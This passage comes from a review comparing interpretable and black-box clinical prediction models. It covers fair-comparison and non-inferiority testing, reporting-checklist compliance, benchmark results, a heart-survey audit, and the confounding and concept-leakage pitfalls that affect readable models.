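| A tuned black box with the same raw inputs | what the readable form costs |
| The same hybrid with placebo concepts | whether this theory matters, or any set of named inputs would do |

Placebo concepts are questions of the same number and style as the real ones but with no connection to the theory. For the Facebook photographs, examples might be whether a photo shows a round object or was taken indoors. Such questions are useful because they may still predict the outcome a little by picking up age or income. If the theory's questions reach an AUC of 0.72 and 20 sets of placebo questions range from 0.70 to 0.73, the benefit came from reducing each photo to a few numbers rather than from the theory. Researchers should write the placebos before they look at outcomes. Shuffling the real scores among patients is no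 substitute, because it destroys all the information in them and almost any concept would beat it.

The hybrid should be compared fairly with other models. An existing score should receive its inputs in the form its designers intended, but PECARN did not when a language model searched notes for its signs. A black box should be tuned as much as the hybrid. Shukla and Barboi's delirium study shows how a weak comparison model can mislead. Their hybrid uses logistic regression to combine separate boosted-tree models for the patient, the operation and the anaesthetic. Its AUC was 0.899, compared with 0.849 for the best of the models that received all 74 inputs at once.

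However, the operation model alone reached 0.879 with only 12 of those inputs. A well-tuned model should not lose that much by receiving 62 more, so the competing models probably had poor settings. Training another boosted-tree model with the hybrid's settings and all 74 inputs would have separated the effect of the clinical grouping from the effect of the settings.

### When two models count as equally good

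People who defend readable models often want to show that a hybrid is about as good as a black box, which is difficult. The test should be paired, with both models predicting for the same patients and the analysis using the difference between them. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.025. If the models had been tested on different patients, the difference between the AUCs would have a margin of error of ±0.069. On the same patients the two AUCs rise and fall together, and with a correlation of 0.8 the margin shrinks to ±0.031. To estimate this margin, researchers can resample the test patients with replacement many times and calculate the difference between the AUCs in each sample.

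Now suppose that the hybrid's AUC is 0.01 lower, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.041 to +0.021. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 0.04. Many papers would still conclude that the two models perform equally well, even though the difference between almost any two models will be non-significant if the study is small enough.

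A non-inferiority test starts from the largest loss that researchers would accept in exchange for a readable model. If this margin is 0.02, the hybrid passes only if the whole interval lies above −0.02. In the example it fails, and the result is inconclusive. With 16 times as many patients and the same difference, the interval would run from about −0.018 to −0.002. The hybrid would then be significantly worse than the black box and also non-inferior to it, because the loss is real but smaller than the researchers had agreed to accept. An equivalence test limits the difference in both directions.

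Researchers must choose the margin before they see the results, or they could pick one that the hybrid happens to meet. The margin must also be small enough that differences within it don't matter in practice. Ebrahim registered margins in advance and sorted each comparison into "equivalent", "better", "worse" or "inconclusive". To check the margins, the study included a perfect model that predicted every patient's true risk. In 12 of the 48 main scenarios, even this model was classed as only equivalent to logistic regression in average error, so the margins were generous.

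Matching a poor model is not worth much either. Ebrahim tested how many patients each model needed for adequate calibration. A network called TabPFN-3.5 tied with logistic regression in 9 of 12 settings, but only because neither model was adequately calibrated even with 3,000 patients, the largest number tested. A hybrid that matches a black box should therefore also have to beat the existing clinical score.

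### Checklists, and how many studies follow them

Two checklists cover most of this procedure. One of them, TRIPOD+AI (2024), has 27 items, in 52 parts, on what a paper should report. Authors should explain how they chose the first set of inputs and when they measured each one, justify the number of patients, and give results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. They should also publish the full model so that others can calculate a new patient's risk. For a hybrid that uses a language model, this would have to include the exact questions and the language model's version. Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI does not measure quality, so a paper that openly describes target leakage could satisfy it.

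PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is for judging quality. Moons and colleagues divide it into 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, because how well a model was built doesn't determine how well it was tested. The questions cover the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. Several apply directly to theory-based inputs, such as whether the inputs were available at the moment of prediction and whether the people who scored them were unaware of the outcome. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither checklist focuses on whether a model's explanations are sound.

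Compliance is poor. Ghimire and colleagues reviewed 1,063 neurosurgery studies with the PROBAST checklist and rated 962 at high risk of bias and none at low risk. More than half (58%) had only internal validation or no validation, and no study measured a model's effect in practice. Three reviews in other fields counted how often researchers checked calibration and net benefit: *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* (age-related muscle loss), *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use*, and the review of liver failure.

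| Field | Reviewed | Reported calibration | Reported a decision curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery | 1,063 studies | 36% | 18% |
| Muscle loss | 28 studies | 36% | 21% |
| Opioid use after surgery | 35 model results | 63% | 31% |
| Liver failure | 1,417 external validations | 10% | not given |

Only 5 of the 35 opioid results came with an external validation, a calibration check and a decision curve together.

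Reported compliance with TRIPOD+AI varies widely. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, found that machine learning studies met 28.4% of the items on average, and that none of the 53 studies fully reported a sample size calculation. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, on oesophageal cancer, gives a median of 64.8%. The gap is partly because nearly all of the COVID-19 studies appeared before the checklist existed, and partly because Partheniadis and colleagues credited an item only if a paper covered every part of it. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system so that such figures can be compared across fields.

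## What comparisons with black-box models have found

Many studies have fitted a readable model and a black box to data from the same patients. The readable model is usually a plain logistic regression, so these studies measure how much accuracy the simplest readable form loses, and reveal less about models that use curves or about hybrids. Their results depend heavily on how fairly the researchers compared the models and on the kind of data they had.

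### Averages across published studies

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The machine learning methods were mostly decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The review excluded studies of images and other very large inputs. Half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer.

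A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues sorted 282 comparisons of machine learning with logistic regression by whether the comparison was fair. A fair comparison tested performance soundly and gave both models the same candidate inputs, the same method of selecting among them, and the same treatment of continuous measurements and rare outcomes. In the 145 fair comparisons, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better on average, by about the equivalent of raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.81. Unfair tests therefore probably explain much of the published advantage of machine learning.

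The review's estimate of no average difference in AUC is uncertain. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval for machine learning runs from about 0.71 to 0.78, so machine learning could be modestly better or worse on average. The review also mostly compares how well models rank patients by risk, because 56 of the 71 studies did not assess calibration and only one reported a decision curve.

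A newer review, *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict it. The review pooled 12 studies of blocked coronary arteries with 89,143 patients and found that machine learning had an AUC 0.09 higher than traditional approaches. But the traditional approaches were mostly established scores, such as Framingham and Diamond–Forrester, that had been fitted to other patients. Two of the 12 "machine learning" models were logistic regressions, and when a study had several models, the review used the one with the highest AUC. The result is good evidence that a newly fitted model beats an old score, but it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable formula.

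Two smaller reviews differ on which type of model had the higher average AUC. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models for stroke patients who do not recover even though doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine learning models had 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* covers a complication of stomach cancer surgery. Two machine learning models had an average AUC of 0.846 and four regression models had 0.775, but the difference was not significant. Because each average comes from different patients, neither review can show whether a difference in AUC is due to the type of model or to how hard the outcome was to predict in those patients.

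### Benchmarks on hospital tables

*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on the same eight datasets from one hospital in Jining, China. On one dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.785 and the best black-box model had 0.786. The AUCs were 0.887 and 0.901 on a second dataset, and 0.831 and 0.887 on a third.

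The last gap is large enough to matter to patients. At nearly the same specificity (about 67%), the best model identified 88.0% of the patients with the condition and logistic regression identified 83.7%, a difference of about four in every 100 such patients. The best model was TabPFN, a black-box neural network pretrained on simulated tables, which researchers call a tabular foundation model. It takes data from a hospital's training patients as part of its input and predicts without further fitting.

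Complexity alone did not improve performance. TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, had an AUC of 0.350 on the dataset where TabPFN did so well. Reversing its predictions would have given 0.650, so something probably went wrong in training or set-up. Wu and colleagues did not test an EBM or any other model with readable curves. The largest gap they found, 0.056, is therefore the loss from using straight lines, and curves might have recovered part of it.

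Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, found less reason to prefer the newer networks. They compared TabPFN, one of these networks, with 12 established models on 12 tasks, with 788 to 139,528 patients each. TabPFN beat the best established model in two tasks and lost in ten, mostly by less than 0.02, and its median running time was 5.5 times as long. The design slightly favours the older models because they picked the best of the 12 after seeing the results. The winners were nearly all boosted trees, which are also black boxes, so the benchmark supports using older models more than using readable ones.

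Results for the same network vary a great deal between datasets. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN*, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.822 and logistic regression 0.728 with the same ten inputs and the same splits. TabPFN also had a better (lower) Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), with 0.182 against 0.221. But the sample was small, and the AUCs had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.09 across splits. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, a study of acute kidney injury, TabPFN had the highest net benefit over a broad range of thresholds. In *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025), foundation models were competitive on emergency department records but did less well on intensive care records from another database.

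The choice of software within one model family can matter nearly as much as the choice between families. On the surgical records of Shukla and Barboi, logistic regression and a random forest had AUCs between 0.809 and 0.821, and one boosted-tree program had 0.849. XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, reached 0.839 after extensive tuning. A team that had tried only XGBoost would have underestimated the AUC lost by using logistic regression by about a third.

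Few benchmarks compare readable models with one another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 such models on 216 general datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best when the outcome was a quantity, and the researchers could predict the ranking from the dataset's characteristics. The ranking was harder to predict for yes-or-no outcomes, which are the usual kind in clinical risk prediction.

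### Ten models on one heart survey

The most thorough recent comparison is *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026). It uses the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's annual telephone survey. Researchers often train heart disease models on this survey and report AUCs near 0.89. The paper examines whether that accuracy came from the models or from the inputs.

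The researchers used data from 442,067 respondents from 2022, of whom 25,108 (5.7%) said that a health professional had once told them they had had a heart attack. They compared ten models for identifying these people, namely logistic regression with and without curves, a random forest, three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), an EBM, an ordinary neural network, and the foundation models TabPFN and TabICL. Before fitting any models, they defined five sets of inputs. The full set includes a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, both of which often follow a heart attack.

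| Inputs | Number | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICL | Range of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.8911 | 0.8927 | 0.8933 | 0.8933 | 0.8905–0.8933 |
| Without angina and chest scan | 37 | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8439 | 0.8440 | 0.8395–0.8440 |
| Also without stroke | 36 | 0.8326 | 0.8354 | 0.8362 | 0.8359 | 0.8309–0.8362 |
| Asked in both 2022 and 2023 | 34 | 0.8389 | 0.8411 | 0.8423 | 0.8420 | 0.8385–0.8423 |
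| Answerable without a clinician | 15 | 0.8192 | 0.8225 | 0.8224 | 0.8222 | 0.8178–0.8225 |

Removing two inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, which is 11 times the difference between the best and worst models on the remaining 37 inputs. Data preparation also mattered more than the choice of model. Adding artificial heart attack cases to balance the two groups, a standard step in this literature, lowered the AUC from 0.843 to 0.809.

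Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of 0.005 for a readable model. The EBM stayed within this margin against all nine other models on every set of inputs. With 37 inputs, it was also equivalent to eight of them, and the exception, TabPFN, did slightly worse than the EBM. TabPFN was at a disadvantage because it received the training data in samples of 10,000 people, whereas TabICL used all 265,240. Even plain logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the best model, so the EBM's curves also added very little accuracy on this survey. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

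Whether the two removed inputs are leakage depends on what the model is for. Angina can precede a heart attack, and the survey does not record which came first. But people with diagnosed heart disease are already under medical care and have little to gain from screening, so removing these inputs gives a fairer test of a screening tool.

### Probabilities and thresholds in the heart survey

The models differed much more in their predicted probabilities than in how they ranked people. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had trained the EBM and the other conventional models with class weights, which make each rare case count for more. When 5.7% of people are cases, balanced weights multiply the odds by about 16.6, so a person whose true risk is 5.7% gets a prediction of 50%. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 23 to 29 percentage points for the weighted models and one point for the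 foundation models, which were trained without weights. The larger gap was not a result of using readable models, because an EBM refitted without weights had a gap of only 0.3 points. Recalibration on the validation set reduced every model's gap to 0.5 points or less without changing its AUC, and all the competitive models then had a positive net benefit at thresholds from 1% to 30%.

The researchers chose a single threshold for women and men so that the model would find about 85% of past heart attacks overall. Among 1,000 respondents, the EBM flagged about 48 of the 57 who had had a heart attack and about 303 who had not. It detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had almost exactly the same gap.

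When the researchers deleted every term involving sex from the EBM, a gap of about four percentage points remained, because other inputs carry information about sex. Adding a correction to each group's starting value reduced the gap to one point but caused about 14 more false alarms per 1,000 respondents. Separate thresholds for women and men worked just as well, since adding a constant to a group's log-odds has the same effect on decisions as moving that group's threshold. They also worked on XGBoost. The EBM's advantage is that an auditor can see where sex enters the formula and which terms the researchers changed.

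Closing the gap in detection between women and men widened the gap in positive predictive value from 3.8 to 7.0 percentage points. Fewer women than men have had a heart attack, so if the model detects the same share of heart attacks in both and raises false alarms equally often, a flagged woman is less likely than a flagged man to have had one. Detection also differed by 24 points between racial and ethnic groups before repair and by 8 points after it. It differed by 60 points between age groups, and closing that gap reduced specificity much more.

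Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested conformal prediction, a method that labels each person "yes", "no" or "either" and guarantees that the label includes the truth for a chosen share of people, here 90%. The guarantee held on average, but the label included the truth for 94% of women, 86% of men and 82% of people aged 60 and over. Setting the method separately for each group restored 90% in every group, but raised the proportion of the oldest group labelled "either" from 59% to 71%. The EBM, XGBoost and TabICL showed the same pattern.

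The researchers also applied the 2022 models and thresholds unchanged to 430,755 respondents from 2023. Each model's AUC fell by less than 0.002, and the models still identified 85.5% to 86.2% of past heart attacks. This is an easy test, because the same agency asked nearly the same questions in the same country a year later.

The audit is narrower than its title suggests. Its outcome is a remembered diagnosis among survivors, so it misses people who died of a heart attack or never knew they had one, and none of the models predicts a future event. Some of the remaining inputs may also be consequences of a heart attack, since a survivor may rate their health lower or have had a check-up more recently. The answers are mostly broad categories, which leave little detail for a complex model to use.

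### Testing explanation methods against a known answer

An EBM's calculation is fully visible, so its importance ranking of the inputs is known exactly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked SHAP's and LIME's rankings against it using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of inputs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

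| Explanation method | Model explained | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 0.884 | 94% |
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | EBM | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | EBM | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | EBM | 0.626 | 81% |

The TreeSHAP row is hard to interpret because XGBoost may rank the inputs differently from the EBM, so a tau of 0.884 could come from a perfect explanation of a slightly different model. The other rows do not have this problem because the explanation and the true ranking concern the same model. KernelSHAP, a slower version of SHAP that works on any model, improved as it used more samples. LIME did not improve with any number of samples. Its ten most important inputs had an overlap score of 0.45 with the true ten, or about six inputs in common. SHAP may also score below 1 for a harmless reason, because it divides the effect of a pair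 of inputs between them, while an EBM can list the pair as a separate term.

### Where black boxes pull ahead

Interpretable models work well on tables with a few dozen inputs. Long medical histories are harder for them because the order and timing of thousands of events may matter. EHRSHOT is a public benchmark of such histories, and *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports AUCs for the baseline models. One of them, CLMBR, is a transformer pretrained on sequences of hospital events.

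| Task | CLMBR | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.848 | 0.799 | 0.721 | 0.701 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.775 | 0.751 |
| Average of six new diagnoses | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.749 |

CLMBR's AUC was on average 0.105 higher than logistic regression's on the three hospital outcomes, but 0.042 lower on new diagnoses. Most of that deficit comes from coeliac disease, where CLMBR had an AUC of 0.557 and logistic regression 0.758. Without coeliac disease, the two models' average AUCs on new diagnoses are about 0.01 apart.

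The lead on hospital outcomes may partly reflect weak inputs for the simpler models. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmark but counted each patient's diagnoses and drugs in 388 broad categories, once for the past year and once for all earlier years. They gave these counts to LightGBM and TabPFN and compared the results with CLMBR and with a pipeline in which a language model summarises the record and a text classifier predicts from the summary. On each patient's earliest visit, the count-based models had the highest AUC on five of eight tasks, the summary pipeline on three and CLMBR on none.

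In the count models that Gao and colleagues call interpretable, only the inputs are easy to interpret, because LightGBM combines 776 counts through many trees and TabPFN is a large neural network. Their result suggests that grouping codes carefully and in medically sensible ways can make up for ignoring the order of events. This is encouraging for hybrids, but it doesn't show that a readable formula would do as well. The language models in their pipeline were small and old by current standards, so the pipeline's three wins may understate what summaries can do.

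The evidence for large models is stronger in cancer prediction. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), foundation models trained on health records predicted cancer three years ahead better than XGBoost predicted it one year ahead. The XGBoost model used only diagnoses, so part of the foundation models' advantage may come from richer inputs. The foundation models did better on one medical centre's records than on a second dataset.

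*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the superiority of machine learning for images and free text as settled. The hybrids described earlier give some idea of the size of the gap. SR-BERT's AUC on crisis chats was 0.07 higher than the better lexicon model's. For diagnosis codes from discharge summaries, the strict concept bottleneck scored 0.24 lower than the system that could use the whole text. Named concepts closed the gap completely only on the knee X-rays, where they nearly define the grade.

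Concepts can also improve a black-box model without making it interpretable, as in the heart-failure model NEURON. In *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid*, Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi (2026) linked diagnosis codes to SNOMED CT terms and fed the result to a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They report a higher AUC than other sequence models, but the network again receives each term as a list of numbers. Its attention weights show which visits and diseases it weighted most heavily, but not how it calculated the probability of death.

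### Why so many models tie

When many models fit the data almost equally well, statisticians call the collection the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a small tolerance ε, it contains every model that satisfies

error of the model ≤ error of the best model + ε

Rudin argues against the trade-off on the grounds that if the set of models with nearly equal accuracy is large, it contains many different kinds of model, at least one of which is likely to be interpretable. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a method by Semenova and Rudin for identifying problems where such a simpler model exists. In the heart survey, all ten models, including two versions of logistic regression, fall within a tolerance of 0.005 in AUC. HACHI's last three rounds used mostly different questions but had nearly equal AUCs, which also suggests a large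 set.

When outcomes are noisy, many different models can have nearly the same accuracy. Suppose that a blood test divides otherwise similar patients into two equal groups, one with a 10% risk and one with a 14% risk. A model that misses this pattern predicts 12% for everyone and has a Brier score of 0.1056, while a model that has learned it scores 0.1052. Most of the error in both scores comes from not knowing which individuals will fall ill, and neither model can remove it. A study would need about 2,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups, more than most of the studies in the 2019 review had. A flexible model searches for thousands of such patterns at once, and in a small sample many of those it finds are due to chance.

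Hu, Zhang and colleagues list further features of clinical tables that favour logistic regression: there are few inputs, experts chose them for their importance, and their effects are often close to linear. They cite an estimate that random forests may need more than 20 times as many outcomes per input as logistic regression. A simple bound from learning theory in Dziugaite and colleagues' paper also favours simpler models when data are limited. The extra error from limited data shrinks roughly with the square root of C/m, where C measures how flexible the set of models is and m is the number of patients. Halving that error takes four times as many patients, so a very flexible model is at a disadvantage until m is large.

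Flexible models can predict poorly from small samples even when their curves are readable. In the simulations of Ebrahim, a GAM trained on 200 patients was the worst model, with predictions that differed from the true risk by 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for logistic regression. The foundation models did well, which suggests that complex models do not always need more data. Across 1,000 randomly drawn designs, their calibration error was clearly lower than that of logistic regression in 25% to 38% and clearly higher in none. Their prior training on millions of simulated tables seems to make them less prone to overfitting than a model fitted from scratch.

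The Rashomon argument makes it likely, but not certain, that an accurate readable model exists, and it provides no method for finding one. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of a readable model that is hard to find. A rule of the form "A or B or C", in which each letter is a short list of conditions that must all hold, is easy to read, but nobody knows a fast general way to learn the best rule in that form. Learning becomes easy if the computer may rewrite the rule as a list of three-way combinations, but with 20 yes/no inputs there are 64,000 possible combinations, and the result can be far too long to read. In practice, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that models explicitly optimised to be short took significantly longer to train.

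### How much accuracy a readable model may cost

Some medical researchers object to giving up any accuracy to make a model interpretable. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) describes their argument and then responds to it. The objectors argue that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials have shown that they work. In their view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is interpretable accepts worse outcomes for patients in return for a debatable gain in transparency.

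Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine does not treat all tools like drugs. For example, only trained specialists may operate a radiography machine, because somebody has to recognise when it fails. They add that a simple algorithm with well-prepared inputs can match a complex one, and that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before anyone runs an expensive trial. They believe most models are discarded this way, but give no figures. They think the acceptability of a loss of accuracy depends on the case.

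The comparison with drugs also depends on evidence that risk models rarely have. Trials measure a drug's effect on patients before it comes into general use, but none of the 1,063 neurosurgery models in Ghimire and colleagues' review had been tested this way. A high AUC on old records is much weaker evidence. In the pneumonia project, for example, the most accurate networks had probably learned that asthma protects patients. The objection would be much stronger if a black box had passed a good trial and a readable model had not.

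Rudin disputes that choosing an interpretable model means accepting a loss of accuracy. For tables of meaningful inputs, most of the evidence supports her, including the fair comparisons in the 2019 review, the heart survey, and Caruana and colleagues' study of 100,823 readmission cases, in which readable curves tied with boosted trees. Interpretable models don't always match black-box ones, though, and the fall-risk tool was 0.03 behind XGBoost even after reweighting. The evidence suggests that black-box models are more accurate for free text, some long records, and certain tables, such as the Jining dataset, where TabPFN found four more patients in every 100.

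The gap in accuracy matters most where a missed case can be fatal. On the Israeli helpline's chats, the lexicon regression missed about half of the suicidal callers at its chosen threshold, and SR-BERT missed about a fifth. Part of that difference comes from the choice of thresholds, but SR-BERT's higher AUC suggests that it would still miss fewer callers at the same number of false alarms. A helpline that chose the regression because it is easier to interpret would have to justify that choice to the people responsible for those callers.

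## Working out what the explanation shows and what it does not

If the helpline chose the readable regression, its staff would know exactly how each phrase in a chat affects the prediction. The formula would be much weaker evidence of why callers become suicidal, which staff might also want to know. Suppose a model of suicidal thoughts gives loneliness a weight of 0.7, so that being lonely doubles the predicted odds. People could use this weight to support four different claims.

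| Claim about | In the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's calculation | The model doubles the odds for a lonely person | The formula |
| An association in the data | Lonely people in the sample had suicidal thoughts more often than otherwise similar people | Accurate inputs, enough people, and refits that give a similar weight |
| A cause | Loneliness leads to suicidal thoughts, so relieving it would prevent some of them | A trial, or strong assumptions about how lonely people differ from others |
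| The theory | Loneliness matters for the reason that the interpersonal theory gives | Successful predictions that rival theories don't share |

An interpretable model shows exactly how it calculates a prediction, but this does not settle the other three claims. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, warns that clinicians may wrongly assume causality when an explanation is based only on correlation.

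### When good care hides a danger

Asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data because patients with asthma received good care. In an invented example of how large such an error can be, patients on drugs that suppress the immune system come to hospital with an infection, and doctors send all of them straight to intensive care.

| | On the drugs | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would die without treatment | 30% | 12% |
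| Treatment they receive | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Die after this treatment | 6% | 10% |

A logistic regression fitted to the hospital's records sees only the last row. Its weight for the drugs is the difference between the two groups' log-odds:

ln(0.06 / 0.94) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.75 + 2.20 = −0.55

The model therefore multiplies the odds of death by 0.57 for a patient on the drugs. Without treatment, the weight would have been

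ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.12 / 0.88) = −0.847 + 1.992 = 1.145

which multiplies the odds by 3.1. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would send these patients home first. Among 1,000 of them, 300 would die instead of 60.

The weight of −0.55 is still a correct description of the records, and more data would only make it more precise. Adding treatment as an input would not help, because everyone on the drugs received the same treatment. The hidden risk would show up only if some of them had missed intensive care. If 50 patients had missed it because the beds were full, about 15 would have died, giving an estimated risk of 30%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. If doctors had chosen whom to leave out, they would probably have picked the least ill, and the estimate would be too low.

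Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, sort the inputs of a risk model by their causal role. Some, such as smoking, cause the disease. Others, such as a shadow on a lung scan, are signs that the disease produces. Confounders, such as the make of the scanner, change the measurement but not the disease. Ordinary training treats all three alike, so a sign can have the largest weight in a model even though removing it would do nothing for the patient. Das and Tan want predictions to change when a patient's smoking changes and to stay the same when the scanner changes. They propose this as a framework and do not test it on patients. Their equations also make the outcome depend only on the disease and chance, with no term for treatment, so they could not represent the error in the example.

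### When two inputs overlap

A weight can also have a surprising sign because another input carries much of the same information. For example, in an invented survey of 1,000 people, most of those who feel lonely also feel hopeless.

| Group | People | With suicidal thoughts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless and lonely | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Hopeless, not lonely | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Lonely, not hopeless | 130 | 10 | 7.7% |
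| Neither | 370 | 37 | 10% |

Overall, 17.0% of lonely people and 13.2% of the others have suicidal thoughts, so a regression with only one input, loneliness, gives loneliness a weight of +0.30. A regression with both inputs gives hopelessness +1.10 and loneliness −0.29. Loneliness has a positive weight in the first regression because lonely people are much more often hopeless. Adding hopelessness as an input makes the comparison one between equally hopeless people, and among them the lonely ones have suicidal thoughts slightly less often.

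Neither citing +0.30 as support for the interpersonal theory nor citing −0.29 as a refutation of it would be justified. If loneliness makes people hopeless, some of its harm comes through hopelessness. Holding hopelessness fixed removes that part from the weight, so +0.30 is the better guide to the effect of relieving loneliness. If hopeless people instead withdraw from others and become lonely, −0.29 is the better guide. Both conclusions also assume that no third factor, such as poverty or illness, affects both loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The counts in the table would be the same in either case, so evidence about the direction of cause and effect has to come from outside the data.

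### Equally accurate models with different stories

Anyone interpreting the loneliness weight of −0.29 should first check whether it would hold in a slightly different sample. The usual check is to resample the people in the survey with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and refit the model each time. Here loneliness would have a positive weight in about 9% of the refits, because the estimate depends heavily on the 230 people who are lonely or hopeless but not both. Hopelessness would have a positive weight in nearly all of them.

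When each refit also selects its inputs again from a longer list, closely related inputs can replace one another. Blood urea and creatinine, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose urea appears in 55% of the refitted models, creatinine in 48%, and at least one of them in 98%. The data then support the claim that kidney function helps predict the outcome, but not the claim that urea matters and creatinine does not. A paper that published only one of these models would not show readers that the two inputs can replace each other.

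HACHI's successive question sets, written by a language model, raise the same problem. BC-LLM, the same group's earlier method, combines the predictions of many question sets. Feng and colleagues prove that with enough patients the search settles on the sets of questions that predict best, even if the language model's initial ideas are poor. The proof does not show that these questions identify causes. In the infection example, the best-predicting set would include the immune-suppressing drugs and give them a misleading weight.

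Resampling cannot detect that kind of error either. Every resample draws on the same patients, treated in the same way at the same hospital, so the weight for the drugs would be negative in nearly every refit if the dataset is large.

### When a concept score carries more than its name

Concept bottleneck models add another difficulty, concept leakage, in which the score for a concept also carries information about something else. Five yes/no answers have only 32 possible combinations, so they can carry little extra information, but graded scores can carry much more. If a network scores one knee X-ray 0.81 for bone spurs and another 0.84, a doctor would read both as "yes", but the prediction step can use the difference, and the network may have learned during training to use it to encode something other than bone spurs.

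*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested for this on the knee X-rays by giving each model only one of the ten concepts. The figures are the typical error in the arthritis grade for the concept with the largest gap and for all ten concepts together.

| Concepts available | Joint training | Sequential | Independent | True concept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth only | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
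| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Predicting the grade from the true value of the tenth concept alone gives an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model, using only a single score labelled as that concept, had an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten. The score must therefore have contained much information about the grade that the concept itself lacks. The researchers concluded that independent training might be the only method that works as intended. They also made heat maps showing which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept, and found that the "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, though they concede that this result may come from a flaw in the heat maps.

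Separate training does not remove the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Since neither concept was true of any image, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A score reflects how far an image is from the network's dividing line between "4" and "not 4", and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. For instance, a 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, and such differences help to separate odd from even.

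Their other experiment is closer to a clinical model based on an incomplete theory. The outcome was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the model had concepts for only two of them. With only the correct yes/no values for those two, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because when exactly one of them holds, the missing condition decides the outcome. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third condition. The weights were also wrong, making one of the named conditions look more important than it was.

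Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this into a measurement:

leakage = share of the uncertainty about the outcome that the predicted score removes − share that the true concept removes

They average this over the concepts and use a similar measure for information about other concepts. When they deleted concepts from the list, leakage rose in 14 of 15 kinds of model. It also rose in 7 of 9 when the final step was a weighted sum but the true relationship was more complicated. Both conditions are common in theory-informed models, since a theory rarely covers everything that affects an outcome and researchers like a simple final formula. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy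 concepts don't include, so training may encode that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

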